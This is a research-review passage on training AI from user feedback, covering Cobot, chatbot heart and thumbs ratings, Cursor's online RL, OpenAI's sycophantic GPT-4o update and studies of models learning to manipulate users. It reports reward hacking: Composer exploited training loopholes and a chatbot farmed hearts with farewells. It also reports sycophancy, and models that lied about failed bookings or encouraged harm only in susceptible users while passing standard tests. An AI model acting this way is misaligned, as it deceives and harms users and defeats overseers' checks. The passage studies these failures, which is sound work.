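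Sharing data lets other researchers reuse feedback that was hard to collect. Pref-GUIDE, for example, used the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers. Kharyal and colleagues released every participant's original ratings, including the scale each person chose. Open data also make errors easier to find. Kharyal and colleagues' p-value for the final Hopper scores is consistent with a test on six personal averages, which is the correct approach, but their p-value for Reacher appears to be based on five people per method, although seven took part.

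However, if many teams reuse data from the same 50 people to develop algorithms, the algorithms may come to suit those 50 better than anyone else.

Shared platforms make it easier to collect new data in the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran their games on CREW, a platform their research group developed for studies of people working with AI agents. If four laboratories each tested 16 trainers on the same game with the same interface, they would have 64 trainers in total. The analysis would have to allow for differences between laboratories, but these differences would also show whether the result depends on who runs the experiment.

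Finally, researchers can report the result for every trainer. An average success rate of 60% for eight trainers could mean that everyone reached 60%, or that six reached 80% and two failed completely. These are very different outcomes for a product. Kharyal and colleagues plot each participant's results separately, and Zhang and colleagues show what percentage of trainers got their agents to a given score at each stage of training. In the two maze games, more people reached these scores with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. Such plots need no extra data and take up little space, even with 50 trainers.

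## Feedback from users of deployed systems

A company whose product has millions of users can learn from a single click by each of them, whereas a laboratory study may need to recruit trainers for an hour each. But the users choose when to respond and usually aren't trying to teach, so their feedback is harder to interpret.

### Cobot and its few dedicated trainers

An early experiment of this kind took place in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chatted and acted by typing. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software character that learned from anyone who met it there between May and October 2000. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic from the sports pages, introducing two people, remarking on how quiet the room was, or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with a typed command. Cobot also counted gestures that people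 already used in LambdaMOO, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker feedback.

In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. The average of 12 per user is misleading, because 218 users gave 20 or fewer, while one, User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total. Most users took little interest in training Cobot, although *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that for much of its time in LambdaMOO, people interacted with it more than with any other user, human or artificial.

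Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which people announce that they agree with a statement, and Cobot's policy for User M came to choose them 99% of the time. Mixing the policies kept User M from deciding what everyone else saw. The policy for another active trainer, User S, chose social commentary 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. For most users, the policy stayed close to random because they had given too little feedback or had no clear preferences.

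The average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people tired of actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped responding. Users M and S both gave feedback less often over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. That fits the second explanation, but they may also have become bored, and the experiment had no comparison group to distinguish between the two.

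### How often chatbot users react

Chatbot developers can collect feedback through buttons or look for approval and annoyance in users' next messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart reaction that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. Two other papers used language models to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified all user messages, while *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages.

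| Source | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Hearts on 0.1% of the chatbot's messages | – |
| Jin and colleagues | Praise in 1.25% of user messages | Renewed requests with feedback, 26.5% of user messages |
| Peng and colleagues | Praise in 1% of follow-ups | Complaints or corrections in 17% of follow-ups |

In most of the laboratory experiments, trainers gave more praise than criticism. Chatbot users criticize more than they praise, probably because they have to type something to get a better answer but can move on without replying when they are satisfied.

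The exact shares are uncertain. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, a far higher share than in the automatic counts. GPT-4o-mini labelled these and 74 other conversations, and found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback.

A large company can collect enough feedback even if only 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained their system on 100,000 hearts, which would require about 100 million messages at that rate.

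### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues first trained a model to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart, using the 100,000 messages with hearts and 900,000 without. They then trained the chatbot on this probability together with scores for helpfulness and safety, which came from models trained on paid raters' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight of hearts varied. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest combined score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

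In an A/B test, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight of hearts | Hearts, relative to the first version | Helpfulness score, relative to the first version | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000, too large a difference to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its p-value of 0.034 is valid only if prompts are independent, but one person may send many. If this clustering raised the variance by 30%, as in the example of museum visitors who came in families, the p-value would be about 0.06.

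The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. It also learned to end conversations, because people often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This is a credit assignment error, since the program credited the farewell with a heart that may have been for the whole conversation.

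*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, describes the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users also tended to rate concrete answers rather than the clarifying questions that came before them, so a model trained on the ratings favoured long answers over questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted ratings as a direct reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

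### Learning from complaints and accepted code

A complaint, like a correction, can show what to change. Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, then trained the model to make the rewrite more probable relative to the original. In a test with ten people, the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's in 72.6% of comparisons.

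This result depended on filtering out most of the noise. In an automated evaluation, training on filtered data raised the model's score by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without filtering. The filter used a conventional reward model, so judgments collected outside these conversations still had a large influence. Users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with answers reconstructed by the model they were training.

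Liu and colleagues had less success. They trained small models on new answers from GPT-4o-mini, which was given either the user's complaint or only the original request. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised one small model's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on a test with short questions, but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on a test with longer, harder questions. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

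Programmers give feedback simply by using or ignoring what a coding tool offers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

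0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers had fewer bad ones to ignore.

The same company retrains Composer, its agent for longer programming tasks, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test in which users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. It gives no margins of error.

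Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes. The training program originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers closed the first loophole by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

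### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

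The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Based on OpenAI's account, the ratings likely contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI published no separate test of each change, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

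User approval also influenced the decision to release the model, although it was hardly an independent check, because the model had learned to earn high user ratings. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model, and most automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

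OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the effects of taking training on user approval further in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to make answers that received positive feedback more likely and those that received negative feedback less likely. Language models played the users in four settings.

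| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
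| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that these users would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave them such encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose every user approves of honest advice 60% of the time. Susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time, and other users approve of it 10% of the time.

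| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 60.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 60.6% |

The third policy earns the most approval, so training favours it. But it raises average approval by only 0.6 percentage points, so a company that looked only at averages would see a slightly more popular product.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying about the booking to discouraging the user from making one, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the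 trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward this behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, not how common they are.

### When approval is evidence of benefit

In the corridor, approval is good evidence of success because the trainer can see whether the robot is getting closer to the charger, and the robot can get a "good" only by doing so. Approval stops being good evidence if the trainer cannot judge the behaviour or the agent can get approval another way. For example, a traveller who cannot see that a booking failed may approve of a false confirmation, and a chatbot can get heart reactions by saying goodbye.

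Collecting ratings from more users does not solve this problem. Suppose 80% of travellers approve of the false confirmation and 30% approve of an honest error message. With ten ratings of each, the honest message might get more approval by chance, but ten million ratings of each would show clearly that users approve of the false confirmation more often.

Since 2024, several studies have examined how people judge flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they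 were no more likely than other participants to say the chatbot they chose gave the most useful advice.

Other results suggest that users dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extreme flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 398 people to discuss policy or get comments on an email with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level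 AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), mildly supportive answers got higher ratings than critical or excessively flattering ones. Training on approval may therefore make a model less likely to contradict people, even if it doesn't produce obvious flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for more serious harm. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The study also found about 50 cases in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and many had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so the harm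 could not have been detected from their ratings.

### What users know that paid raters do not

The main argument for learning from users is that feedback from paid raters has limitations too. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the public. Raters also judge answers to other people's requests without knowing what the answers were for. For example, a programmer who deletes a suggested line of code knows something about the project that a rater would not.

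Users also want different things. Jin and colleagues summarized the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% wanted detailed answers and 36% wanted short ones, so a single set of guidelines cannot satisfy both groups. Variety among users seems to help training, since data from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten users. Peng and colleagues also found that having more users improved their reward model. The model, trained only on users' reactions, beat several much larger conventional ones at recognizing correct answers despite misleading differences in style, but did worse on some other tests.

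Users' feedback can be wrong in ways that checking it against guidelines would reveal. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints among about 186,000 examples. With these corrections, the smaller of their two models preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for giving in to an improper request.

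Paid raters can be misled too. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured riskier answers. However, Williams and colleagues argue that raters are harder to exploit individually, because the chatbot usually has no information about them.

This suggests matching the source of feedback to what is being judged. Users are a good source on whether an answer was too long or whether they kept the code, but checking whether medical advice was sound or a booking exists requires evidence that does not depend on how the user felt.

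### Who responds, and compared with what

Users who give feedback may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot answers 700 of 1,000 requests well. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down, the company receives 7 positive and 15 negative ratings, so only 32% are positive. If an update with a friendlier closing line makes satisfied users twice as likely to press thumbs-up, the positive share rises to 48% even though the answers are no better.

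*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that some kinds of answer attract more reactions than others. A model trained to count silence as disapproval, as the one that predicted hearts was, therefore partly learns what makes people react.

Statistical corrections can help if the developer knows something about who responds. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses the approximate rate of thumbs-up ratings and how much more common thumbs-down ratings are. In tests on a public dataset with simulated gaps in the feedback, its estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality. An error of that size could easily be larger than the difference between two versions of a chatbot. Developers could also ask a random sample of users for a rating, though many would ignore the request.

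Field data often lack a control group as well. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the model, its users and the people who chose to give ratings may all have changed. Their data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages were more likely to be active a week later. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but those who gave more hearts may simply have already liked it more.

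An A/B test provides a control group, and companies can run one with more people than any laboratory could recruit. Han and colleagues' test shows that their training caused the 28% increase in hearts, but it cannot show that users were better off, because the training aimed to increase hearts. To test whether users benefit, a company would have to assign them at random and measure something the agent was not trained to raise, such as whether the code still works a month later or whether people regret a decision they made on its advice.
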